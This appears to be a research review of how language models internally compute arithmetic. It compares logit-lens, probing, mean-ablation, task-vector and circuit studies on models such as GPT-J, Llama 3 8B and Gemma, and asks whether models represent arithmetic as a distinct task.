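The second model that Baeumel and colleagues tested, GPT-2 XL, solved at most 8% of the prompts in any set, yet numerals appeared in the lens at its first layer. They thought this very unlikely to reflect an understanding of the task, because the first layer has had no chance to combine information from the prompt. That reason does not apply to layer 9 of the larger model, but the result shows that numerals can appear in the lens without the model recognising the prompt as arithmetic.

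The logit lens is another source of doubt. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that it systematically gives some tokens more probability than the model's final layer does. This bias was about 4 or 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. For comparison, the bias between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. Their alternative, the tuned lens, applies a linear map and adds a constant to each layer's vector before decoding it, with both trained to make the decoded prediction match the final one. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer of GPT-NeoX-20B, the model that Baeumel and colleagues later studied with the logit lens.

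The tuned lens shows the same pattern of early candidates and late answers in tasks without arithmetic. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) gave four models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama 3 8B, tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as answering multiple-choice questions with a letter from A to D or labelling reviews "positive" or "negative". The permitted answers usually rose to the top of the ranking within the first half of the network, and the model chose between them in the second half.

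Gupta and colleagues also tested this causally in Pythia-6.9B. They took the vector at the last position of a review prompt and inserted it at the same layer of a multiple-choice prompt. The model still answered with a letter when the swap was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later one. Information about the permitted answers therefore controls the output from the middle layers on. The rise of numerals in GPT-NeoX-20B may reflect the same kind of information.

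The lens also misses information that the model is already using. Baeumel and colleagues replaced the output of single attention modules with the output from a prompt that differed only in its operator. At layer 14, this cut the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%, so the operator affected the model's answer 23 layers before the lens displayed a plus sign. The answer might also be present well before the lens displays it.

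GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) are also old by current standards, and Baeumel and colleagues leave open whether newer models behave the same way.

### Replacing the first half of the network with averages

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *All for One*, asking how little computation a model needs to get a sum right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31), and developed their method on sums of three numbers between 0 and 100. They rebuilt the model's computation in three stages.

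In the waiting stage, no position receives information about the particular tokens elsewhere in the prompt. The researchers skip the first W layers and give each position an average vector:

x̃(t) = E[ m(x′, t, W) | x′(t) = x(t) ]

Here x(t) is the token at position t, and m(x′, t, W) is the vector the model computes at that position after W layers when given prompt x′. The average E runs over prompts that pose the same kind of problem and have the same token at position t. Mamidanna and colleagues call this context-aware mean ablation.

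In the transfer stage, the last position can read every other position, while each of the others can read only itself and the start-of-text marker. In the final stage, the last position is also limited to itself and that marker.

Take the prompt "37 + 25 + 14 =" with W = 15:

1. The position of 37 keeps its true vector, because only the opening marker comes before it.
2. The position of 25 gets its average vector over prompts that begin "A + 25", for many values of A. This vector still encodes 25 and still reflects a context with a number and a plus sign before it, but contains nothing about 37.
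3. The position of 14 gets an average over many values of the first two numbers.
4. The last position holds the same token in every prompt, so its average is a single fixed vector, identical for all sums of this form.
5. In layers 15 and 16, the last position reads the others. One head in layer 16 attends to the first number, and two heads in layer 15 attend to the second and third, so 37, 25 and 14 all arrive.
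6. From layer 17 on, the last position receives nothing more from the numbers, and the remaining layers have to produce 76 from what it already holds.

In this reconstruction, the position of 14 never receives 37 or 25, so the partial sum 62 cannot form there. *Memory or Reasoning?* (2025) reports a similar sequence for mixed expressions, in which the model parses the whole expression and attention heads then gather the information at the last position. For some expressions, an intermediate result at the last position does matter for the final result.

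Mamidanna and colleagues define faithfulness as accuracy on the prompts that the full model gets right:

F = P( subgraph answers correctly | full model answers correctly )

For A + B + C, faithfulness stayed high when the averages replaced up to the first 15 layers, but collapsed at 16. The subgraph with 15 layers of averages and two of transfer had a faithfulness of 0.995 on both A + B + C and A − B − C, and 0.710 on the multiplication of two numbers. Its score of 0.312 on A − B + C is hard to interpret because the full model solved only 30% of those problems. The transfer layers also matter in the intact model, where blocking attention from the last position to the other tokens in layer 15 alone caused a large drop in performance on every task.

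The figure of nearly half the network applies to the Llama models but not to the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In those two, the best subgraphs had only 9 waiting layers and 7 or 8 transfer layers, and reached faithfulness between 0.44 and 0.79. GPT-J's transfer layers, 9 to 16, roughly match the layers in which Stolfo and colleagues saw attention carry the numbers to the last position.

The experiment shows that Llama-3-8B can still produce the right sum when the last position has no information about the particular numbers for the first 15 of 32 layers. Until then, that position holds only information common to all prompts of that form. Mamidanna and colleagues call this early processing task-general, and give as an example "understanding that the next-token prediction requires three-operand arithmetic".

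Mamidanna and colleagues also tried four replacements that leave out the common context, and all four had a faithfulness of zero. The first inserted each token's starting vector directly at layer 15, and the second averaged over random tokens instead of arithmetic prompts. The third let each token attend only to itself and the opening marker during the waiting stage, and the fourth ran each token through the early layers as a separate prompt. These failures show that the later layers need more than the identity of each token, but not that the missing information is the task. A starting vector is unlike anything layer 15 normally receives, and an average over random text may be too. A token processed alone also lacks its place in the expression, such as whether it is the second number or the third. The researchers mention both problems, but the four tests cannot distinguish between them.

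Performance fell when the waiting stage ended too early, with restricted attention starting at or before layer 6. The number positions could then no longer receive information from neighbouring positions, and they also lacked the context that the averages would have supplied. Context therefore seems to be useful at the number positions within roughly the first seven layers, though that context may be no more than "a number after a plus sign".

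### The missing control

The averages all came from arithmetic prompts of the same form. The fixed vector at the last position is an average over problems with the same operation, either addition or subtraction. The method itself therefore supplies the task, a limitation it shares with Nikankin and colleagues' circuit. It also supplies the plus sign and the expectation of a numeral, so the experiment cannot show which of the three the later layers use.

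A better test would take the averages from a different task with the same tokens. Because a position cannot attend to later tokens, the instruction has to come first, as in "Calculate: 37 + 25 =" and "Copy: 37 + 25 =", which are identical after the first word. For each shared position, researchers would compute one average over calculating prompts and one over copying prompts. They would then insert each in turn at layer 15 while preventing the last position from attending to the instruction. The test requires a model that reliably copies when instructed to.

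If the model answered 62 with the first set of averages and 37 with the second, the vectors at the shared positions would already contain information about the task by layer 15. Repeating the swap at earlier layers would show where that information first appears. If the model answered 62 both times, the numbers and the plus sign would be enough to start the addition, whatever the instruction.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) offers a precedent for changing the source of the averages. It describes a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. An average over such sentences would have kept information that they all share and that helps with the task, so the researchers averaged over altered sentences with the same grammar but no single plausible recipient.

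### The same subgraph on words, stories and code

Mamidanna and colleagues then tested their Llama-3-8B subgraph, which has 15 waiting layers and two transfer layers, on the same two-number problems posed in other formats. The full model solved at least 99% of the problems in every format except bare symbols, where it solved 96% of additions and 90% of subtractions.

| Format | Example of an addition | Faithfulness, addition | Faithfulness, subtraction |
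|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 37 + 25 = | 0.854 | 0.987 |
| Statement | The sum of 37 and 25 is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Question | What is the sum of 37 and 25? Answer: | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instruction | If you add 37 to 25, you will get | 0.995 | 0.905 |
| Word problem | John has 37 cookies. Jane has 25 cookies. Together they have | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Python | a = 37; b = 25; print(a + b) # should print | 0.001 | 0.020 |

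The researchers found the subgraph using sums written in symbols, but it also works on sums written in words, so it does not depend on a plus sign. It fails almost completely when the sum is embedded in a story or in code. Mamidanna and colleagues think it fails because these prompts require semantic understanding, which needs additional components.

The averaging method suggests a different explanation. If the researchers followed their usual procedure, they computed each average for the cookie story from the same story with other numbers. The words "Together they have" would then be constant, so the averages would keep whatever the early layers compute from them, including that the story requires addition. The averages do erase number-specific information that one token has passed to another. In the intact model, the word "cookies" might pick up the number before it, and the "a" inside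 the print command might pick up the value 37. The last position may normally read the numbers from such later tokens, but in the subgraph those tokens never receive them.

On this account, the failure comes from the route the numbers take, not from an inability to recognise the story as arithmetic. Mamidanna and colleagues tested only one subgraph on these formats. Shortening the waiting stage, or letting the other tokens attend to one another, might restore the answers, and testing this would help separate the two explanations. A later section covers how consistently the answer itself appears at the same depth across formats.

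### The order of signals in Llama 3 8B

Yan's study of addition, in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B, traces the order in which different properties of a sum become decodable. It used prompts such as "Calculate: 66+75 = " and trained separate linear probes on the last position at every layer. Yan describes four stages:

1. Formula structure, meaning which number comes first or whether the two are equal. The probe for two-digit sums peaked around layer 10.
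2. Carries and sums. Accuracy on carries climbed from about layer 14 and came close to its ceiling by layer 19. Accuracy on sums rose steeply between layers 16 and 19.
3. The individual digits of the answer, which the probes read reliably only after about layer 28.
4. The output. The correct next token first took the top place in the logit lens somewhere between layers 23 and 32, most often at layer 29.

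The first stage's probe only distinguished some additions from others, so it does not show that the model recognised arithmetic as a task. The order of the stages depends partly on how Yan trained the probes. The structure probe had about 10,000 examples, while each carry probe and digit probe had 1,000. A probe with more data can detect a fainter signal, which favours finding structure at an earlier layer. The third stage is the most doubtful. In the experiment on sums, each probe chose among ten neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in their last digit. These probes succeeded by layer 19, but the separate probe for the last digit of any three-digit answer became reliable only about nine layers later. The digit is evidently present earlier in some form, and the delay may reflect the wider range of answers and the smaller set of examples.

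The early date for structure and the result of the averaging experiment can both be true, because information can reach the last position before the model needs it. To compare the two numbers, the last position must have received something about both by layer 10, whereas Mamidanna and colleagues found that it needs neither before layer 15. Their averages give every addition the same vector at the last position, which erases any early comparison, and the subgraph still adds. Addition does not depend on which number comes first in any case. Yan makes no causal claim.

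In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide causal evidence about the order in Llama 3 8B, using short word problems of the kind on which the subgraph failed. They took the last position's vector from a story that amounts to 5 + 3 and inserted it, one layer at a time, into a story that amounts to 11 − 7. At layers 13 and 14, the swap made 18 more probable, which is the first story's addition applied to the second story's numbers (11 + 7). From layer 15, the swap also transferred the first story's numbers, so probability shifted from 18 towards 8, and by layer 18 the answer had settled on 8.

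Yan's results for this model can be compared with those of Mamidanna and colleagues. Yan counts the starting vector as layer 0, so Yan's layer numbers are one higher.

| Layer | Signal at the last position | Method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 | Order of the two numbers | Linear probe | Yan |
| 13–14 | Operation, in word problems | Activation patching | Cheng and colleagues |
| 15–16 | The numbers, in bare sums | Averages and restricted attention | Mamidanna and colleagues |
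| 15–16 | The numbers, in word problems | Activation patching | Cheng and colleagues |
| 16–19 | The sum | Linear probe | Yan |
| 18 | The answer, in word problems | Activation patching | Cheng and colleagues |
| About 24 | Correct answer among the three likeliest tokens | Logit lens | Mamidanna and colleagues |
| 23–32 | Correct token first becomes the likeliest | Logit lens | Yan |

Two groups using different methods and different kinds of prompt both found that the numbers arrive at layers 15 and 16, which is good evidence for the timing. The claim that answers come late needs qualifying, because in the table, probes and patching place the answer at layers 16 to 19 of 32, soon after the numbers arrive, while the logit lens shows it at least four layers later. Part of the delay that Baeumel and colleagues saw in GPT-NeoX-20B may likewise occur after the model has computed the answer but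 before it has put the answer into a form that the lens can decode.

None of these signals separates arithmetic prompts from other prompts. The operation signal at layers 13 and 14 comes closest, since it appears before the numbers and affects what the model does with them. But Cheng and colleagues also extracted it from stories with letters in place of numbers, where the correct response is an expression such as x − y and the model has nothing to compute. When they inserted the vector from one of these stories into a story that amounts to 5 + 3, 2 became a more probable answer than 8. The signal therefore means something like "subtract", and it is present whether the model has to carry out the subtraction or only write it down.

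## Does an internal representation of the task control what the model does?

For many tasks, an internal representation of the task does control the model's behaviour. Researchers can take an activation from a prompt that demonstrates a task, insert it into a prompt that does not, and get the model to perform the task. They have also done this for single arithmetic operations, such as adding a fixed number. None of the studies described here has inserted or removed a signal for arithmetic in general.

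### Task vectors and function vectors

The idea comes from two 2023 studies of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt while its parameters stay the same. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted a single vector that could stand in for the examples. For antonyms, their procedure works like this:

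1. Give the model some examples and an unrelated query, such as "big → small, early → late, happy →".
2. Save the vector at the last arrow after a chosen layer in the middle of the network. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "fast →", with no examples, and overwrite the vector at the arrow with the saved one, after the same layer.
4. Let the remaining layers carry on. If the model answers "slow", the saved vector has supplied the task.

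The model cannot have worked out "slow" in step 1, because "fast" was not in that prompt. Hendel and colleagues tested seven LLaMA, Pythia and GPT-J models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks. With the vector, the models kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10 to 20% with neither. The task closest to arithmetic was naming the next letter of the alphabet. GPT-J scored 16% on it with neither, 86% with examples and 100% with the vector. None of the tasks involved calculation, and Hendel and colleagues left open whether their findings would extend to arithmetic.

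In another test, the examples in the prompt demonstrated "next letter", but the inserted vector came from "change to upper case". The model wrote the upper-case letter 77% of the time, so the vector at one position largely overrode examples that the model could still read.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector out of attention heads. Continuing with antonyms:

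1. Average each head's output at the last position over 100 antonym prompts, each with ten examples.
2. Shuffle the answers in other prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrate anything ("big → late, early → small"). Replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and record how much the right answer gains:

   effect = P(right answer, head replaced) − P(right answer, head unchanged)

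3. Repeat this for every head and for other tasks, and keep the heads with the largest average effect. In GPT-J the researchers kept 10 of 448.
4. Add up the antonym averages of those heads. The sum is the function vector for antonyms.
5. Add it to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt without examples, about a third of the way through the network.

A function vector is added to the model's hidden state at the last position, whereas a task vector replaces it. On six tasks, adding a function vector raised accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. These figures count only queries that the model could answer when given examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "The word 'x', means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x in 55.2% of cases with the vector and 1.5% without it.

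Todd and colleagues argue that the vector starts a computation and does not itself contain the answer. Suppose it worked by moving a word's vector to that of its opposite. Then

big + v = small and small + v = big,

which gives 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. The later layers must therefore do some of the work. Consistent with this, the vector had almost no effect when the researchers added it near the end of the network.

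### Does the vector contain more than the answer type?

A function vector contains information about the answer type. When Todd and colleagues applied the output layer directly to the vector for capital cities, the most likely tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid. They then replaced function vectors with new vectors that gave the same probabilities to the most likely tokens, to test whether this information was enough to make the model do the task.

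| Task | Accuracy with the function vector | With a vector matched on the top 100 tokens | With a vector matched on all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalising a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Matching the top 100 tokens is closer to knowing the answer type, and it achieved almost nothing on four of the six tasks. The last column is a looser test of this idea because it matches the probabilities of all the roughly 50,000 tokens. These constrain a vector of a few thousand entries very tightly, so a vector that matches them all carries far more information than the answer type.

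The matched vector scored 58.1% on capital cities, an exception that matters for arithmetic. A model given a country's name and a push towards the names of capitals needs little further information. The prompt "37 + 25 =" may be similar. It contains the numbers and the operator, so a push towards numerals might be enough to get 62. The word "fast", however, does not specify the task, so the answer type is not enough. Todd and colleagues' result therefore shows that vectors can carry more than the answer type, but not that a vector for arithmetic would have to.

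### Readable at every token, usable at few

Li and colleagues could identify the task with a probe at every formatting token in Gemma 3, but working task vectors came mainly from the colon before the answer. Differences in vocabulary between tasks might have helped the probe, so they repeated the test on nine list tasks that shared a vocabulary, such as choosing the first of five words or reversing a list. The probe's accuracy stayed high, although some of these tasks still differed in the length of the list or the answer. The main findings also held in Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

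They then tested how the readable information relates to the usable kind. In Gemma 3 27B, they trained classifiers on the tokens whose vectors did not transfer and tested them on the colon, whose vector did. The classifiers identified every task correctly outside the list operations, and 75 to 81% of cases within them, where guessing would give about 6%. So the same readable signal is present at both kinds of token, but it only partly overlaps with the differences between tasks in the colon's vectors. For the simpler tasks, 40 to 60% of the classifier's direction lay within the 20 main directions of variation among the usable vectors, compared with 10 to 25% for most list operations. A direction that separates arithmetic prompts from other prompts may likewise be a poor choice for an intervention, even in a model that has a usable signal for arithmetic.

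None of the 14 simple tasks required the model to compute with numbers in the prompt. Three involved counting letters in a word, colours in a three-word list, or fruits in a three-word list. For most tasks, a vector taken after more examples worked better, but the vectors for counting colours and fruits were the exceptions. Even after 32 examples, they recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves produced in all three sizes of Gemma 3. Both tasks also transferred poorly in Qwen3.

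Having a numerical answer does not by itself explain why a task fails to transfer. Counting the letters in a word was not among the failures, while translating into French and choosing the first of five words both failed in Qwen3. Li and colleagues suggest that counting items in a list requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, and that a single vector may not capture this process or be able to restart it. Overwriting the last position may also erase information already gathered there. This should be a smaller problem for addition in Llama 3 8B, because Mamidanna and colleagues found that the last position needs no information about the particular numbers before layer 15. A vector inserted earlier would therefore erase little that the sum depends on.

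A task vector's effect can also be brief. Li and colleagues tried prompts that combined unrelated tasks, such as giving the antonym of one word and then the maker of a product. A vector taken from the colon made the models do only the first part. Vectors for the later parts formed at the commas between the answers. When those were moved to the matching commas of a prompt without examples, the models did the next part with 20 to 46% accuracy. If calculations work the same way, a signal found before the first step of a long solution may not last through the later steps.

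### What "task recognition" means for attention heads

Research on in-context learning uses "task recognition" in a narrower sense than this report does, to mean identifying the set of possible labels. For example, a model asked for the sentiment of film reviews has recognised the task if it answers "positive" or "negative", even if it picks the wrong one. "Task learning" means learning which text goes with which label.

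Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that specialise in each. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and checked their results on five other models of 3 to 34 billion parameters. Their scores rely on the output layer, which holds one vector u for each token and computes that token's logit by multiplying u with the residual stream. If a is a head's output at the last position and P is the projection onto the space spanned by the labels' vectors, then

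recognition score = ‖Pa‖

learning score = average over wrong labels of a · (u(right) − u(wrong)) / ‖Pa‖

A head scores high on recognition if much of its output lies in the directions of the labels, whichever label it favours. It scores high on learning if that part of its output favours the right label over the wrong ones.

The researchers ablated the top 3% of heads of each kind on seven text-classification datasets. Removing the recognition heads cut the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy also fell sharply. Removing the learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%. Task recognition and task learning therefore depend on largely different heads.

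They also inserted the heads' outputs into prompts without examples. Outputs from the recognition heads raised accuracy on the classification tasks to the level that examples produce. Outputs from the learning heads worked better for writing a positive or negative review, which has no fixed set of labels.

When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels "negative" and "positive" in the examples with 0 and 1, removing the recognition heads had little effect, even though the model still had to sort the same text by sentiment. These heads therefore depend on the particular label words rather than on the task.

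In arithmetic, the labels would be numerals. A recognition head would favour numerals equally after "What is 37 + 25?" and "Repeat the first", so it would respond to the type of answer. A learning head would favour 62 over other numerals, but so might any head that helps with the sum. Neither score could detect a head that marks a prompt as arithmetic without favouring any numeral, because both measure only the part of the output that points towards the labels. The recognition score would also become less selective with more labels. With two labels, a random vector in Llama 3 8B has on average 2/4,096 of its squared length in the label space. With 1,000 numerals as labels, the share could reach 1,000/4,096, or about a quarter.

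### Vectors that make a model add

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, extracted function vectors for addition. Each prompt contained five examples of adding a fixed number k from 1 to 30, such as "12→17" and "40→45" for k = 5, followed by a query such as "23→". The prompt contains no plus sign and doesn't specify k, so the model has to infer both the operation and k from the examples. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was right 87% of the time.

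An optimisation procedure picked out 33 of the model's 1,024 heads. Adding their averaged outputs to "23→", with no examples, gave the right answer 85% of the time. Choosing 33 heads by Todd and colleagues' method gave 31%. The researchers then split each head's output into a part common to all values of k and a part specific to one value:

h(k) = h(average) + [h(k) − h(average)]

The specific part was not needed in 30 of the heads. Accuracy was still 79% when only three heads, in layers 13 and 15, kept it. With the original prompts, which included the examples, removing it from those three heads cut accuracy from 87% to 43%.

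The specific part encodes k, the amount to add. In each of the three heads, it lies almost entirely within six dimensions, whose values rise and fall as k increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 25 and 50. Together, these dimensions encode k's units digit and rough size. A model could represent this amount without representing addition.

Any signal that means "add" or "calculate" would be the same for all 30 values of k, so it would belong to the common part. Hu and colleagues suspect that in many heads the common part mainly stores formatting, such as the requirement that the answer be a number. Their ablations cannot confirm this because they left the common part in place. To distinguish "output a number" from "add", they would have had to replace the common part with one from another task that has numerical answers.

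The tasks also exclude k = 0, which would mean copying the number. If the six dimensions extend smoothly to zero, the vector for copying might be the vector for adding zero. The model would then have no boundary between number retrieval and arithmetic, at least within this family of tasks.

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compares copying with adding. The query has the form "37@25", and the examples show the model whether to copy the first number, copy the second or add the two. All three tasks have the same input format and answer type, which makes this the best-matched comparison of arithmetic with number retrieval among the task-vector studies discussed here. In Llama 3 8B, the task vectors for the three tasks formed separate groups when projected onto two dimensions with linear discriminant analysis. But this method picks the axes that best separate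 groups labelled in advance, so separation is unsurprising when the original space has 4,096 dimensions. Results from inserting the addition vector into the model would have been more informative, but for these tasks the paper presents insertion results only for blends of the two copying vectors.

They also mixed examples of the three tasks in one prompt. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B each gave appreciable probability to the answers of at least two tasks at once. In Llama 3 8B, task vectors from mixed prompts lay between those of the separate tasks, in proportion to the share of examples from each task. The selection between copying and adding therefore seems to be a matter of degree, so an experiment should test whether the probabilities of 37 and 62 shift gradually, as well as whether the answer changes.

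An experiment on Gemma 2 9B comes closest to making a model calculate instead of copy. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave the model false sums such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". With 16 examples, it answered 7, as the pattern requires, in 86% of tests. Six attention heads carried the extra 1. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these heads with those from ordinary sums, the model never added the extra 1 and got every ordinary sum right. Replacing six random heads had little effect.

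They then added the outputs of these six heads and three weaker ones to a copying prompt, "2=2" followed by "3=". Together, the outputs favoured 4. Each head had a different effect. One favoured the digit after the input, another suppressed the digit before it, and a third favoured all larger digits.

Here an inserted signal pushes the model from repeating a number towards computing with it, as a signal for arithmetic should. However, Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism in multiple-choice questions where the examples shift every answer by one letter, and in a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet. The attention heads therefore seem to carry something like "move one step along", which applies to letters as well as numbers.

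### An operation is not a category

The gap in this evidence is easier to see if a task vector is written as a sum of parts. Let n stand for "the answer is a numeral", c for "this needs calculation", and o for the particular operation:

v(add) = n + c + o(add)

v(subtract) = n + c + o(subtract)

v(copy) = n + o(copy)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves o(add) − o(subtract). The c disappears, so swapping one arithmetic operation for another cannot reveal a general marker. This limitation applies to Cheng and colleagues' swap between addition and subtraction, and to Ye and colleagues' ablation, which used replacement outputs from ordinary sums. The difference between v(add) and v(copy) does contain c, but it also contains the difference between the two operations. Alternatively, c may be zero, in which case the model would represent adding, subtracting and copying separately,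 and adding would be no closer to subtracting than to copying.

Task representations do not always add up so neatly, but Todd and colleagues found cases in which they do. In GPT-J they built a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list:

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

The model answered correctly 60% of the time with the composed vector, 15% with a vector extracted from the task directly, and 32% with ten examples. For translating the last word into French, a vector composed the same way reached only 6%.

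To find c, researchers would need to obtain vectors for several operations and show that those for addition, subtraction and multiplication share a part that the vector for copying lacks. None of the studies described here makes this comparison. Sahoo and colleagues' steering test concerned types of reasoning and was too small to be conclusive even about those. A later section proposes an experiment that swaps the direction for calculating with the direction for copying.

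There is also a reason to expect task vectors to encode single operations. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that an inserted vector works like a single representative example. If so, inserting a vector from addition prompts would have much the same effect as writing "3 + 4 = 7" before the question, which demonstrates addition but doesn't indicate that subtraction belongs to the same category.

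Most of these vectors come from prompts in which the model has to infer the task from examples, whereas "What is 37 + 25?" states the task outright. Function vectors can also come from written instructions, according to a 2025 study by Davidson and others that Li and colleagues cite. But a separate vector that encodes the task may be less necessary when the prompt contains a plus sign.

Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, used prompts that state the operation in words to test whether the activation difference between two operations on numbers also works on letters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For an integer such as 3, Shan took the model's activation when asked for the previous number and subtracted its activation when asked for the next one. Adding this difference when the model was asked for the letter after i moved probability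 from j towards h, the letter before i. The shift was larger than with random vectors of the same length or with differences taken from the wrong pair of operations.

This was the only one of 36 combinations of wording, symbols and operations that passed in two separate rounds. The low number is only weak evidence against transfer, because the model first had to perform the operations almost perfectly, and only 12 combinations met that condition in the first round and 6 in the second. Shan also computed a new difference for every input, so the result does not provide one fixed direction for "previous instead of next". The difference came from integers and worked on letters, so it seems to represent the order of a sequence, which is no more specific to arithmetic than the shift by one in Gemma 2 9B.

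## Does arithmetic use different components from other tasks?

Arithmetic uses partly different components from other tasks, as most tasks do. In five models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the connections that matter most for calculating an expression differ from those that matter most for spelling it out. But the spelling-out connections alone recover most of what the calculating connections recover on sums.

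### The late MLPs of GPT-J

The first section mentioned an early comparison by Stolfo and colleagues. From pairs of arithmetic questions with different numbers, and similar pairs for other tasks, they calculated how much of the total indirect effect (IE) in GPT-J came from the late MLPs, those in the later half of the network, at the last position:

share = Σ log(IE + 1) over late MLPs at the last position / Σ log(IE + 1) over all MLPs at all positions

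The late MLPs' share of the effect was 4.2% for factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, compared with the 40.2% for arithmetic and 8.7% for number retrieval already reported. For factual questions, a main source of the effect was the early MLPs at the name of the subject. The share for arithmetic fell to 4.4% when the two sums had the same total, so the late MLPs mainly contribute information about the result. In Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic, it fell from 33.5–43.2% to 5.8–7.5%. The retrieval and factual tests covered only GPT-J.

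These shares show where the model does the computation, but not that the late MLPs are used only for arithmetic. In number retrieval, attention can bring the finished answer to the last position, which leaves little for the late MLPs to add. A stricter control would require the model to combine two pieces of non-numerical information. The shares also depend on what differs between the paired prompts. In the retrieval task, the strongest effect was at the name of the object in the question, so the pairs apparently differed in that name and not in the numbers. A large effect there lowers the late MLPs' share even if their own contribution is unchanged.

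Stolfo and colleagues also compared tasks within the MLP at layer 19, using numbers from 1 to 20. For each task, they ranked the 4,096 entries of the MLP's output vector by indirect effect, then measured how much the top 400 overlapped between tasks. Sums in digits and sums in number words shared 50% of their top entries, while sums and number retrieval shared 22 to 23%. Sums and factual questions shared 9 to 10%, about what two random rankings would share (400/4,096, or 9.8%).

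The retrieval task also has a number as its answer, so the answer type cannot explain most of the overlap between the two kinds of sum. But the comparison covers only one layer of one model and does not account for the size of each effect. Stolfo and colleagues call the entries neurons, but each entry sums contributions from many neurons in the sense used earlier, so two tasks can affect the same entries through different neurons.

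A separate experiment kept the numbers and changed the operator, for example by asking for the product of 11 and 7 instead of their sum. The late MLPs' share was 31.4%. But changing the operator also changes the answer, from 18 to 77, so this figure reflects information about both the operation and the result. The original experiment is better evidence of whether addition, subtraction, multiplication and division share a location. The effect of the late MLPs peaked at layers 19 and 20 for all four.

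### Calculating an expression and spelling it out

In their 2026 study of circuits, Kisako and colleagues kept the expression the same and changed what the model had to do with it. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ten tasks, with 500 pairs of prompts for each. Four of the tasks shared one set of expressions:

| Task | Prompt | Answer | Expression in | Answer in |
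|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum in digits | The answer to 2 \* 12 + 3 = is | 27 | digits | digits |
| Sum in words | The answer to two times twelve plus three equals is | twenty-seven | words | words |
| Spelling out | The spelled-out form of 2 \* 12 + 3 is | two times twelve plus three | digits | words |
| Writing the formula | The numerical formula for two times twelve plus three is | 2 \* 12 + 3 | words | digits |

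This design tests both of the simpler explanations from the first section. If the prompt's notation determined the circuit, the circuit for sums in digits would resemble the one for spelling out, which also starts from digits. If the answer type determined it, that circuit would resemble the one for writing the formula, which also ends in digits.

The other six tasks were word problems, finding the part of an expression to calculate first, finding the head word of a phrase, matching a verb to its subject, matching a pronoun to a person, and naming a category ("roses, and other" → "flower").

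A circuit here is a set of edges, meaning connections along which one attention head or MLP passes its output to a later one. Testing every edge by patching would take too long, so the researchers estimated each edge's effect with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. For a sum it works like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt with 2 \* 12 + 3 (the clean prompt) and on one with 13 − 4 + 9 (the corrupted prompt). The answers are 27 and 18.
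2. For each sending component i, subtract its output on the corrupted prompt from its output on the clean one. Call the difference d(i).
3. For each receiving component j, calculate how a small change to its input would affect the logit of 27 minus the logit of 18. This is the gradient g(j).
4. Repeat step 3 on T blends of the two prompts' starting vectors, moving from the corrupted prompt towards the clean one, and average the gradients. The researchers used T = 5.
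5. Multiply the two to get the edge's score:

   s(i→j) = d(i) · (1/T) × [g(j) at blend 0 + … + g(j) at blend T − 1]

6. Keep the 2.5% of edges with the largest scores, ignoring the sign.

An edge scores highly if the sender's output differs between the prompts and the receiver's input affects the choice between the answers. The researchers then measured the overlap between the circuits for tasks A and B as intersection over union:

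IoU = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in at least one

Two random circuits of this size would have an IoU of about 0.013. The overlap was low for most pairs of tasks, but relatively high between the two kinds of sum and between spelling out and writing the formula. The circuits therefore grouped by what the model had to do, rather than by the notation of the prompt or the type of answer.

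### Most tasks have different circuits

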